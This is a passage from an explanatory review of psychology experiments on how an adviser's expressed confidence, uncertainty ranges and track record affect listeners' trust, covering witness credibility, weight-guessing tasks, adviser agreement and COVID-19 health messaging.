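| Other people's preferences, 95% range | | 34.8% | 40.8% |

The other two studies measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the adviser's number. In a football study, it was 0.30 without the range and 0.32 with it, a difference that chance could explain. In the other study, 3,622 people predicted in July 2020 how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. The weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52 when the forecast included a 95% range, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

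These effects are small but consistent. The range led people to follow the advice in about three more choices per hundred in the sports studies and six more in the study of preferences, and it increased how often they followed advice in 11 of the 12 studies. If ranges made no difference, the chance of an increase in at least 11 studies would be about 0.3%, the same as getting at least 11 heads in 12 coin tosses.

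Even when the advice included a range, people usually kept their own guess when they should have taken the advice. In every study that offered good advice, that advice was closer to the truth on average than the participants' own predictions.

People also followed bad advice more when it came with a range. In one baseball study, they did so even though the adviser's predictions were random numbers and worse than their own. In another, Gaertig and Simmons gave some people good advice and others random advice, and found no sign that the range affected the two groups differently. Ignorant advisers can give a range as easily as they can say "I am sure", so they can start giving ranges if listeners learn to trust advisers who do.

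### Why a range might persuade

One explanation is that a range makes the adviser seem more competent. In the study of preferences, people estimated how many of 100 survey respondents had given a particular answer, such as preferring politics to sports. On a nine-point scale, they rated the adviser's accuracy at 5.37 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range, although the best guess was the same. When Gaertig and Simmons adjusted for these ratings, the range's effect on people's choices shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2. But people inclined to follow the advice for any reason may also have rated it as more accurate, so this doesn't prove that higher ratings caused the choices.

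People followed the advice about equally often whether it gave a 75% range or a wider 95% range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people value the sign that an adviser has taken uncertainty into account more than the exact amount of it. They expect this to hold only for ranges of a reasonable size, so people would probably not value a forecast of "between 0 and 200 points".

Another explanation is that a range lets people see when their own guess is far off. If a model gives 140,000 to 158,000 deaths, someone who guessed 170,000 can see that their number is very unlikely under the model, while someone who guessed 150,000 can see that theirs is plausible and may feel free to keep it. The COVID-19 study's results fit this explanation. Seeing the range raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among people whose first guess was outside the range, and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 among those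 whose guess was inside.

The same split appeared in the baseball study with random advice. The range raised advice-following from 46% to 59% when the person's guess was outside it. When the guess was inside, advice-following rose only from 26% to 28%, which could be due to chance.

Some people may follow advice more often only because they have lost faith in their own guess, without trusting the adviser more. The study of preferences gives some evidence against this explanation, because the range didn't change how accurate people thought their own predictions were. Most of those predictions were outside the range, so a widespread loss of confidence should have lowered the average rating. Greater trust and lost confidence could both play a part, and the analysis that separated guesses inside the range from those outside it was exploratory.

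### Saying that one is certain

In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) found that people often judged explicitly "certain" statements to be less trustworthy and reliable than statements that didn't mention certainty (*Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*). Under the confidence heuristic, by which confidence persuades, "I am certain" should instead be more convincing than a plain statement. Teigen and Juanchich accept that this heuristic has consistent support, including a recent replication.

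In a first, exploratory study, participants imagined two men in a pub giving the distances to nearby towns. One said that a town was 50 miles away. The other said, "I am certain" that another town was 50 miles away. When asked which man seemed more confident, 58% of participants chose the one who simply stated the distance. If half of the roughly 320 participants saw this version, the result is only just distinguishable from an even split. It doesn't suggest that saying "I am certain" makes a speaker seem more confident, and is only weak evidence that it makes him seem less confident.

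Teigen and Juanchich give two reasons why the word "certain" might backfire. People don't normally say "I am certain it is raining" unless someone disagrees, so a claim of certainty can suggest that the matter is in dispute. The word also suggests that the speaker is making a judgment rather than reporting a measurement. Consistent with this, people found "I am certain" less credible than the impersonal "it is certain". They also thought climate predictions had more agreement behind them when the predictions didn't mention certainty.

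Some of the difference is about precision rather than honesty. "It is certain that Henry made four errors" allows for the possibility that he made five. In one study about a programme that would save 200 lives, most participants took the plain statement to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. Someone who rates a "certain" number as less reliable may only mean that it could be too low.

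None of this shows that hedging increases trust, because the plain statements weren't hedged either, and the speakers who made them sounded confident without saying they were.

### How these findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if confidence in manner and certainty in content are different things. Speakers show confidence in manner by sounding as if they know their subject, and certainty in content by predicting only one outcome. For example, someone can say in a firm voice that a game could end in many ways.

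The Bayesian example suggests why listeners would respond differently to "I am not sure" than to a numerical range. A phrase should raise trust if experts are more likely to use it than novices are. People who know little say "I am not sure" more often, so it counts against the speaker. Anyone who knows football knows that nobody can predict a score of exactly 45 points reliably, so an expert would be more likely to give a range.

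Price and Stone's results are harder to reconcile with the other findings. People preferred their overconfident adviser, whose advice differed in content because he gave more extreme probabilities. There are two possible explanations, though both are guesses. Perhaps a flat promise about an uncertain event sounds foolish, while a "95% chance" merely sounds bold because it still admits some doubt. Students may also have believed that a skilled adviser can tell which stocks will rise.

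Listeners also differ in how they judge confident advisers. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was highly certain, which makes sense if these people expect an adviser's confidence to match how predictable the event is. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested the opposite about a similar trait. Students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. The results may differ because enjoying thinking is not the same as questioning a first impression.

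Most people may not separate the two kinds of doubt very carefully. Woo's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, reports five experiments on whether an adviser's wording fitted the kind of uncertainty in the situation. Participants paid limited attention to the fit. When an adviser was unsure even though the evidence was clear, people often became less confident in their own answer, even if the adviser agreed with it. This effect was most consistent when the adviser was an expert and the participant had been much more confident than the adviser.

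### Limits of the evidence

The favourable results for ranges come mainly from sport and other areas where people already know that outcomes vary. In these areas, listeners take a range as a sign that the adviser understands the subject. A range may have the opposite effect when listeners expect an exact answer. For example, a client whose accountant says that last year's tax bill was "between £2,000 and £6,000" will probably wonder whether the accountant has done the work. In the experiments on official statistics, which are closer to this case, a range slightly lowered trust in the number.

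Medicine may also be different. Gaertig and Simmons note that patients may tolerate uncertainty less and may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to their forecast. A doctor can do this without claiming certainty, for example by recommending an operation and giving its chance of success, but the 2023 studies didn't test this kind of advice.

All the participants in the 2023 studies were Americans recruited online, and most were sports fans playing for bonuses of a few cents per prediction. People with more to lose might study the range more closely or want a firmer answer. Every range tested was numerical and came with a best guess, so the studies don't show how people would react to an adviser who gave only a range or described the uncertainty only in words.

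## What happens when an adviser's accuracy is revealed

If people follow the confidence heuristic, they should trust a confident adviser more than a cautious one even after the confident adviser has been wrong. If they only presume that advisers are well calibrated, a mistake should reduce their trust in a confident adviser more than in a cautious one.

### Witnesses who make a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested this with invented courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness either said they were absolutely sure of their testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying that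 a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

Students found the confident witness more credible than the cautious one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict after hearing an uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake as after hearing a confident one who made none.

This experiment had only about 12 students per version, so it is weak evidence by itself. The second had 103 participants, who judged two witnesses with conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the cautious witness more credible. Both witnesses had made a mistake, so the mistake alone can't explain the reversal. Participants also seem to have doubted the confident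 witness's account of the accident because of a mistake about something else.

It makes sense to trust a witness less after a confident error than after a hedged one. A witness who is wrong after saying "I was definitely at the bank" has shown that their "definitely" can't be relied on, which makes their certainty about the accident less convincing too. Saying "I think I was at the bank" would have warned the listener about a possible mistake.

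Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Credibility depended on whether witnesses had been justified in believing what they said, as well as on their confidence and accuracy. For example, a witness who gave the wrong time because a station clock had stopped would be wrong but would have had good reason to be sure.

People seem to acquire the ability to compare confidence with accuracy. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments with adults and children aged 5 and 6. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to judge who was credible, but only the adults thought less of people whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

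### Confidence in words and in manner

In other studies, groups didn't penalize overconfident people. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that people who acted confidently had higher status in a group, and that they kept it when the others saw clear evidence of how badly they had done.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that studies that found a penalty for overconfidence had mostly used spoken or written claims, such as "I am certain", while studies that found none had mostly used nonverbal signs of confidence, such as posture and tone of voice. In five experiments using written descriptions, videos and a live meeting, they tested whether this difference mattered. Participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisers, then learned how well each had performed.

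Before they knew the results, participants preferred confident people to cautious ones, whether they expressed confidence in words or only in manner. After a poor performance, participants thought less of the person who had expressed confidence in words than of the cautious person, but they still preferred the person who had shown confidence only in manner to the cautious one.

Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If an adviser says "I am 95% sure" and is wrong, everyone can see the mismatch. A loud voice doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so the speaker can later deny having claimed to be sure. In the experiments, a confident manner did hurt advisers when it was clearly attached to a claim that could be proved false. This counts against the alternative explanation that a confident manner is so attractive that it keeps its appeal even when the adviser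 is wrong.

If this is right, some overconfident advisers will lose more credibility than others when their records are revealed. An adviser who gives a probability that turns out to be badly wrong can lose credibility, while one who speaks firmly but vaguely may not.

### Guessing weights from photographs

In the witness experiments, people said what they thought of someone in a story. Sah and colleagues tested whether people also act on an adviser's record, using a task with prizes for accuracy. The first of their two studies had 184 participants, more than 90% of them students. The task had four steps for each photograph.

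1. The participant saw a person's head and shoulders and estimated the person's weight by dividing 100% between 14 ten-pound intervals. For example, someone could put 80% on 160 to 169 pounds and 20% on 170 to 179.
2. An adviser named one interval and gave a level of confidence, such as 65%. The instructions said that the adviser had seen a picture of the whole body and so had better information.
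3. The participant could revise the estimate.
4. The participant learned the true weight. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

The researchers invented four advisers and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. Two advisers were confident, 95% sure on average, and two were cautious, 30% sure on average. One of each named the correct interval for all five photographs, and the other two missed by two to four intervals every time.

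Participants then saw five more photographs. The adviser now always named the correct interval but gave no level of confidence, and participants no longer learned the true weight. This tested how much the adviser's earlier record still influenced them.

Sah and colleagues measured trust with a credibility score and the weight of advice. The credibility score was the average of six ratings, for statements such as "My advisor was competent" and "I trusted my advisor".

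The second study had 377 participants, again mostly students, and used only the first five photographs. Some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some had to pay for it, and some received none. The table gives the credibility scores for everyone who received free feedback.

| Adviser | Study 1 | Study 2, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
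| Cautious and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Cautious and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In both studies, participants gave the lowest score to the adviser who was confident and wrong, as the presumption of calibration predicts. In Study 1, confidence helped advisers who were right, but in Study 2 chance could explain the small difference between 4.41 and 4.27.

### Accuracy matters more than calibration

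In both studies, participants rated the cautious adviser who was always right much higher than the cautious adviser who was always wrong. Yet the adviser who was always wrong was fairly well calibrated, since someone who is 30% sure should usually be wrong, while the one who was always right was badly underconfident. The scores therefore don't show that participants cared mainly about calibration.

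If an adviser's stated confidence of 95% is accurate and the five answers are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Adviser | Chance of this record if the stated confidence were accurate |
|---|---|
| 95% sure, five right | 77% |
| 30% sure, five wrong | 17% |
| 30% sure, five right | 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 95% sure, five wrong | About 1 in 3 million |

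Accuracy affected the advisers' scores most, and a mismatch between confidence and accuracy clearly lowered scores only for advisers who were wrong. If participants had judged only calibration, the cautious adviser with five wrong answers would have scored well above the cautious adviser with five right ones.

This is reasonable for someone who wants to guess weights correctly. An underconfident adviser who keeps being right is still useful, because a listener can learn to ignore the hesitation. An adviser who is always wrong is no help, even if they are well calibrated and their low confidence is honest. Sah and colleagues also suggest that participants in Study 1 may have thought the cautious adviser was right by luck.

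### Without feedback, confidence takes over

In Study 2, participants who received no feedback could not tell which advisers were accurate. They rated confident advisers 3.54 for credibility and cautious ones 3.20. The weight of advice differed much more, at 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for cautious ones. The adviser's accuracy made no detectable difference to either measure.

A confident adviser who was wrong every time could move people almost all the way to the wrong answer. The same adviser had the lowest credibility score when feedback was free.

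Participants in the third group could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and they could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a cautious adviser. Out of five chances, participants bought it an average of 0.63 times with a confident adviser and 1.58 times with a cautious one.

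Not buying the feedback could be sensible, because the price was high and the feedback came only after the final estimate for that photograph. It could help only with later photographs, so it was useless on the fifth and last. But the price was the same for both kinds of adviser, so it can't explain why people checked the confident ones less. Perhaps people who heard "95%" thought there was little left to learn. If so, confident advisers' mistakes are less likely to be discovered, even though discovery would damage their credibility the most.

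Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for cautious ones. Among those who bought it, the figures were 0.67 and 0.68. This fits the idea that checking an adviser's accuracy removes the advantage of sounding confident, but participants chose whether to buy feedback, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

### Ratings and behaviour diverge

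The two measures of trust often produced different results. In Study 1, participants rated the confident adviser lower than the cautious one when both were wrong, but the researchers found no matching difference in how closely participants followed each adviser. This second measure, the weight of advice, depended mainly on accuracy and was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

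Participants rated an accurate, confident adviser lower when they couldn't check the answers (3.54) than when they could (4.41). But they followed the advice about equally closely, with a weight of advice of 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. Without feedback, they seem to have reserved judgment when rating the adviser but still relied on the advice in their estimates.

Sah and colleagues suggest that people may not notice everything that influences them, or that the study's behavioural measure was less reliable than the ratings. They also point out that participants without feedback had little else to rely on. Someone looking at a photograph of a face may not fully trust an adviser who has seen the whole body, but following the advice could still be the best option.

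Stanciu and Fiser (2022) offer a further explanation in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*. Each adviser was always right or always wrong, so participants who had feedback only needed to learn which kind of adviser they had, and gained nothing from considering the adviser's confidence on each photograph.

The formula may also have missed some distrust, because Sah and colleagues used the size of a participant's revision but not its direction. Moving away from the advice counted the same as moving towards it. For example, if a participant guesses 150 pounds, hears "170" from an adviser who keeps being wrong, and changes the estimate to 140, the formula gives a weight of advice of 0.5. This could partly explain why inaccurate advisers still scored about 0.5 when feedback was free. The first piece of advice, which participants heard before learning anything about the adviser's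 record, also raised the average.

### Advisers with mixed records

Participants in these studies read advice on a screen from fictional advisers. Real advisers are rarely right or wrong five times in a row, or as far apart in confidence as 95% and 30%, and a mixed record is harder to judge. Students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred an overconfident stock adviser, but he was only 15 percentage points more confident than his rival, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. Sah and colleagues suspect that his overconfidence was too mild for students to notice.

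Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people could correct for milder miscalibration if they had plenty of evidence. Their 60 participants watched pairs of fictional players guess which of two pictures showed a certain alien. Over 120 rounds, participants saw each player's answer and confidence, followed by the correct answer. Every 30 rounds, they also saw a summary of each player's accuracy and confidence. Participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, and because the two players disagreed every time, they had to decide whom to believe.

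When both players were equally confident on average but one was more accurate, participants favoured the more accurate player even when that player was up to about 13 points less confident in a particular case. This was close to the ideal allowance of 15 points.

Participants did much worse when the players were equally accurate and only one was well calibrated. An underconfident player should be believed more than their stated confidence suggests, but participants did not adjust for this and even slightly favoured the other player. When one player was overconfident, participants did not adjust on average, although individuals varied widely.

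People who take advisers' stated confidence at face value will sometimes follow the wrong person. Suppose Marco always overstates his chance of being right by 15 percentage points and Ines is well calibrated. If Marco says 80% and Ines says 70%, these people will choose Marco, even though his actual chance of being right is only 65%. Stanciu and Fiser caution that larger differences and other kinds of adviser need testing, and that people might be more vigilant if they suspected a motive for exaggeration.

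Yuan Chang Leong and Jamil Zaki, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describe three experiments in which participants predicted the price of an invented stock with the help of advisers. Some advisers did better than chance, some did no better and some did worse. Even after repeated experience with each adviser, participants overestimated the advisers' skill and followed them too closely.

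Leong and Zaki used computer models to trace this to two causes. Participants expected too much of the advisers at the start, and then gave too much weight to results that confirmed their expectations. Neither was enough by itself. Someone who starts out too optimistic but learns properly will eventually reach an accurate opinion, and someone with no initial optimism has no favourable expectation to confirm.

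Giving participants accurate expectations at the start removed the bias, but showing them star ratings from earlier participants made it worse because those ratings were already too generous. Publishing an adviser's track record may therefore reduce the bias even when the adviser's reputation doesn't.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

For many claims, nobody can provide a track record. Sah and colleagues give the example of political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too far in the future to check. Even without a track record, a listener can compare an adviser's answers with their own.

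Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge advisers by comparing the advice with their own answers, and give more weight to the comparison when they are confident. A listener who is certain of an answer will think anyone who disagrees is wrong, but one who is only guessing learns little about the adviser from a disagreement.

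In an invented example, Dana answers 100 yes-or-no questions about nutrition. She is sure about 50 of them and gets 45 right. She guesses the other 50 and gets 25 right. Nobody tells her which answers are correct, but she can see three advisers' answers.

- Priya is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with Dana's.
- Tom is right 60% of the time, and his mistakes also have nothing to do with Dana's.
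- Lena is right 60% of the time too, but she and Dana read the same unreliable magazine and so make many of the same mistakes.

For an adviser whose mistakes are independent of the listener's, the expected rate of agreement is:

agreement = (listener's accuracy × adviser's accuracy) + (listener's error rate × adviser's error rate)

Dana is right 70% of the time and Priya 80%, so they should agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the questions. The second term counts the questions they both get wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

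| Adviser | Correct answers | Agrees when Dana is sure (50) | Agrees when Dana is guessing (50) | Agrees in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 80 | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| Tom | 60 | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| Lena | 60 | 45 | 35 | 80 |

If Dana compares only Priya and Tom, she chooses correctly by picking the one who agrees with her more often. The difference is clearer on the questions she is sure about, where Priya's agreement rate is 16 percentage points higher than Tom's, twice the gap across all 100 questions. When Dana is guessing, they agree with her equally often, so those questions don't help her choose between them.

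In this example, the method fails with Lena because she repeats 25 of Dana's 30 mistakes, and Dana counts each one in Lena's favour. Lena appears to be the best adviser by far, although she is no more accurate than Tom. Giving more weight to the questions Dana is sure about doesn't help, because Lena agrees with her most often on those too.

An adviser who never made a mistake would agree with Dana on only the 70 questions she got right. Lena agrees with her on 80, so Lena must share some of Dana's mistakes. Dana could work this out from the total only if she knew that she had 30 answers wrong, and people who share a false belief usually don't know that it is false.

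### Evidence that people use agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung tested their theory with a visual task. Participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, said which box had more and how sure they were, heard an adviser's opinion and gave a final answer. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Only half of the participants learned whether their final answer was correct.

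In the first experiment, 46 people met four advisers whose mistakes were independent of their own. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was well calibrated and always right when saying "I'm sure". The other was no more accurate when sure than when unsure. All four sounded sure equally often, so people couldn't choose between them by confidence alone.

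Participants rated accurate and well-calibrated advisers as more competent and followed their advice more. These effects didn't differ detectably between people with and without feedback, but each group had only 23 people, so the study may have missed a difference. In the group without feedback, the differences in ratings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the differences in the advisers' influence on answers were clear.

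The second experiment varied accuracy and agreement separately. Four advisers were each right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant's first answer either 80% or 60% of the time, covering all four combinations. One of them, like Lena, had low accuracy but high agreement.

Without feedback, another group of 23 people rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy made no detectable difference to these ratings, though it had a small effect on how much people followed the advice. With feedback, accuracy mattered far more, and the preference for agreement shrank, but participants still gave somewhat higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them.

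The third experiment tested whether people gave more weight to agreement when they were confident. Its three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. The first agreed more often when participants were correct and very confident, the second agreed more often when they were correct but unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on their confidence.

Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with them when they were confident, and followed that adviser most, as the theory predicts. This adviser had a clear lead over the one whose agreement didn't depend on confidence, but the lead over the one who agreed when participants were unsure could be due to chance. The evidence that people use their own confidence to judge advisers is therefore only suggestive.

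With feedback, the ratings reversed, and participants preferred the adviser who agreed with them when they were unsure over the one who agreed when they were confident. This makes sense if people want useful advice, since agreement helps when they are in doubt but adds little when they are already sure.

### Choosing whom to hear from

People often choose their advisers as well as deciding how far to follow them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied this choice of adviser in nine experiments with 360 people. Participants first received advice from two computer-generated advisers, then repeatedly chose between them. Some did the dots task without feedback. Others answered questions about when twentieth-century events happened, with or without feedback.

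The table shows how often participants chose the more accurate adviser, or the one who agreed with them more, when the two advisers differed mainly in that respect. An asterisk marks a preference that chance could explain.

| Task | Chose the more accurate adviser | Chose the more agreeing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, no feedback | 57% | 61% |
| Historical dates, no feedback | 45%* | 63% |
| Historical dates, with feedback | 67% | 52%* |

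Without feedback, people preferred agreement in both tasks, but they recognised accuracy only in the dots task. A likely reason is that participants were right about only 59% of the historical questions. For independent advisers, the formula for agreement implies that:

gap in agreement = (2 × listener's accuracy − 1) × gap in advisers' accuracy

In this experiment, one adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 59%. A listener who is right 59% of the time would agree with the more accurate adviser only about 4 percentage points more often, and a listener who is right half the time would agree with both equally often. By a rough calculation, telling the two advisers apart reliably from agreement alone would take more than a thousand questions with each, and participants had 15.

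Agreement therefore helps people least when they most need advice. An expert can recognise another expert without feedback, but a beginner can't.

Feedback appeared to remove the preference for agreement, which fell from 63% to 52% in the historical task, but that difference could be due to chance. The results were clearer when participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and one who agreed with them. They overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser when they received feedback. Without feedback, some consistently preferred accuracy and others agreement.

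Pescetelli and Yeung ran a computer simulation of many people judging each other in this way. When the simulated people made independent mistakes, they learned to trust the more accurate ones even without feedback. When groups shared a bias and had no feedback, people came to trust others with the same bias, and the population split into lasting clusters. With feedback, these clusters didn't form. The simulation works out the consequences of a simple rule and isn't evidence of how real communities behave, but it shows that people could end up in closed groups even if each sincerely looked for the most accurate adviser.

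## Trust after a stated finding or forecast proves wrong

Witnesses and laboratory advisers who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had been confident than if they had been cautious. Scientists and public bodies take a similar risk, because new evidence sometimes overturns what they have announced. Admitting doubt might therefore lower trust in an authority slightly at first but prevent a larger loss later. Most experiments on this idea date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health advice changed quickly and in public.

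### Vaccine claims that later evidence overturns

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people an invented statement from a public health authority saying there was no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no doubt, and another called the finding uncertain without saying why. The other two each gave a reason for the uncertainty. According to Undark's interview with Dries, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, one reason was that few people had received the vaccine so far, and the other was that it was difficult to track what happened to patients.

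Participants then learned that new data did show a link. They rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after this news, and the authority lost less trust if it had expressed uncertainty at the start. Explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do harm.

The participants were mostly young and educated. Dries told Undark that the setup was "very artificial" and that her study can't show whether more openness would have prevented the loss of trust during the pandemic.

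Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in the UK in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective." The others read that it was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then imagined finding more reliable research a week later that put the effectiveness nearer 40%.

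Before the bad news, the group given the confident announcement and the group given the cautious one trusted the representative equally. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but further in the confident group, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.55). With a gap of this size, a randomly chosen person from the cautious group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the confident group about 60 times in 100. Willingness to get vaccinated also fell more after the confident announcement.

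The cautious announcement was wrong too, since 40% is below the bottom of its range. It may have done better because it missed by less, or because the representative had warned that the data were limited. The confident representative also promised more, saying that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate" and that restrictions would end. The cautious one said only that this would "hopefully" happen and that restrictions "may" end. Some of the lost trust may therefore be due to overpromising. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these wordings.

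In December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 people in the UK a manufacturer's estimate of either the safety or the effectiveness of an imaginary vaccine (*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, 2024). Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and some saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could be exact. Later in the survey, the manufacturer reported a worse result, at the pessimistic end of the range. For safety, the reported risk of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

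The range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine at first. Its only initial negative effect was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen either kind of range were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate. The result for safety was similar but fell just short of statistical significance.

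Stedtnitz and colleagues think the range softens the effect of bad news by making it less surprising. People who had seen a range were indeed more likely to say that the new figure was "as expected". But the range did little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine. People who saw a range were also, if anything, slightly more willing to take the vaccine before the bad news, so buffering may not explain all of the later gap. The experiment also didn't measure trust in the manufacturer, so it shows only that a range can protect willingness to act.

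### A warning that advice will change

An authority can also warn people in general terms that its advice may change. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) first reports a test of how much harm a change does. In October 2020, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short messages about COVID-19. Half read versions emphasising that experts had changed their position, for example by first advising against masks and then recommending them. The rest read versions emphasising consistency.

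People who read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower on expertise and 0.36 points lower on trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale, than people who read about consistency. In Canada, but not in the United States, they were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app. Gretton and colleagues had no neutral group, so they can't tell how much of the difference arose because change lowered the ratings and how much because consistency raised them.

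The researchers then repeated the comparison with 1,399 Americans. Half of them first read a 98-word forewarning that better evidence may replace the best available today, which included a request to imagine being a health official who has to keep up. The table shows average ratings of public health authorities on seven-point scales.

| Messages emphasised | Expertise, no forewarning | Expertise, forewarning | Trustworthiness, no forewarning | Trustworthiness, forewarning |
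|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5.30 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| Change | 4.91 | 5.09 | 4.80 | 5.08 |

Reading about changes lowered both ratings by almost 0.4 points among readers who hadn't seen the forewarning, but made no detectable difference among those who had. The forewarning also lowered the authorities' perceived expertise when the messages emphasised consistency, perhaps because it made readers expect changes that didn't happen.

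Whether a forewarning is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely the advice is to change. Taking the averages in the table at face value, a forewarning would make an agency seem more trustworthy on average if the chance of a change was above about 40%, and more expert if it was above about 62%. These thresholds are very rough, since chance could explain two of the four differences behind them. They also hold only if a real agency would get the same benefit. In the experiment, the forewarning came from the researchers, and Gretton and colleagues point out that people might dismiss it as an excuse if it came from officials.

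An explanation may also help less if it comes after the change. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment by Lyons and colleagues (2020) in which a change in advice on antibiotics didn't reduce the credibility of doctors or medical experts. A later message presenting uncertainty as normal had no effect on their credibility either, but there was no lost credibility to restore.

### Who accepts the new advice

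In *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022) tested whether people are more likely to follow an authority's changed advice if it admitted uncertainty at the start, and found opposite results for different people.

In one experiment, 596 Americans were asked how likely they were to clean their mobile phones daily. Everyone then read that health officials did not recommend this. Half also read that a study had found no benefit from cleaning phones but had tested only landline phones. Participants then read in a second message that new research on mobile phones had found a benefit and that officials now recommended daily cleaning.

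The table shows how many people said they were likely to accept the new advice.

| Attitude at the start | Limitation not mentioned | Limitation mentioned | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already likely to clean their phone daily (26% of participants) | 93.4% | 82.1% | 0.54 (0.27 to 1.03) |
| Not likely to (74% of participants) | 55.0% | 66.8% | 1.61 (1.15 to 2.25) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of giving a more favourable answer with and without the limitation, so 1 means no difference. Mentioning the limitation seems to have made the new advice less acceptable to people already inclined to clean their phones, but chance could explain this result because the interval includes 1. The fall from 93.4% to 82.1% is only about nine people.

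The result still counts as evidence, because the difference between the two rows is too large for chance to explain easily. Stating uncertainty early evidently doesn't help everyone equally, and it may put some people off. By a rough calculation, 71% of all participants who had read about the limitation accepted the new advice, compared with 65% of those who hadn't.

The limitation was also unusually embarrassing. People who already cleaned their phones may have wondered why officials based advice about mobile phones on a study of landlines, and trusted the officials' next recommendation less. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure trust. A more ordinary limitation, such as a small sample, might not have had this effect.

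In this experiment, admitting the limitation also made people immediately less willing to accept the original advice (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.47 to 0.84). Their reluctance may have been sensible, because the evidence for the advice was poor and it turned out to be wrong.

### When an "unlikely" event happens

A probability forecast is harder to prove wrong than a claim such as "there is no link". If a geologist gives a 20% chance that floodwater will reach a street and it does, her forecast may still have been right. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested how people judge forecasters in this situation.

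In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert said lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or used both expressions. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had travelled that far, and rated the expert again.

The expert lost credibility in every version. The loss was largest after "unlikely", smaller after "unlikely (20% likelihood)", and smallest after "20% likelihood".

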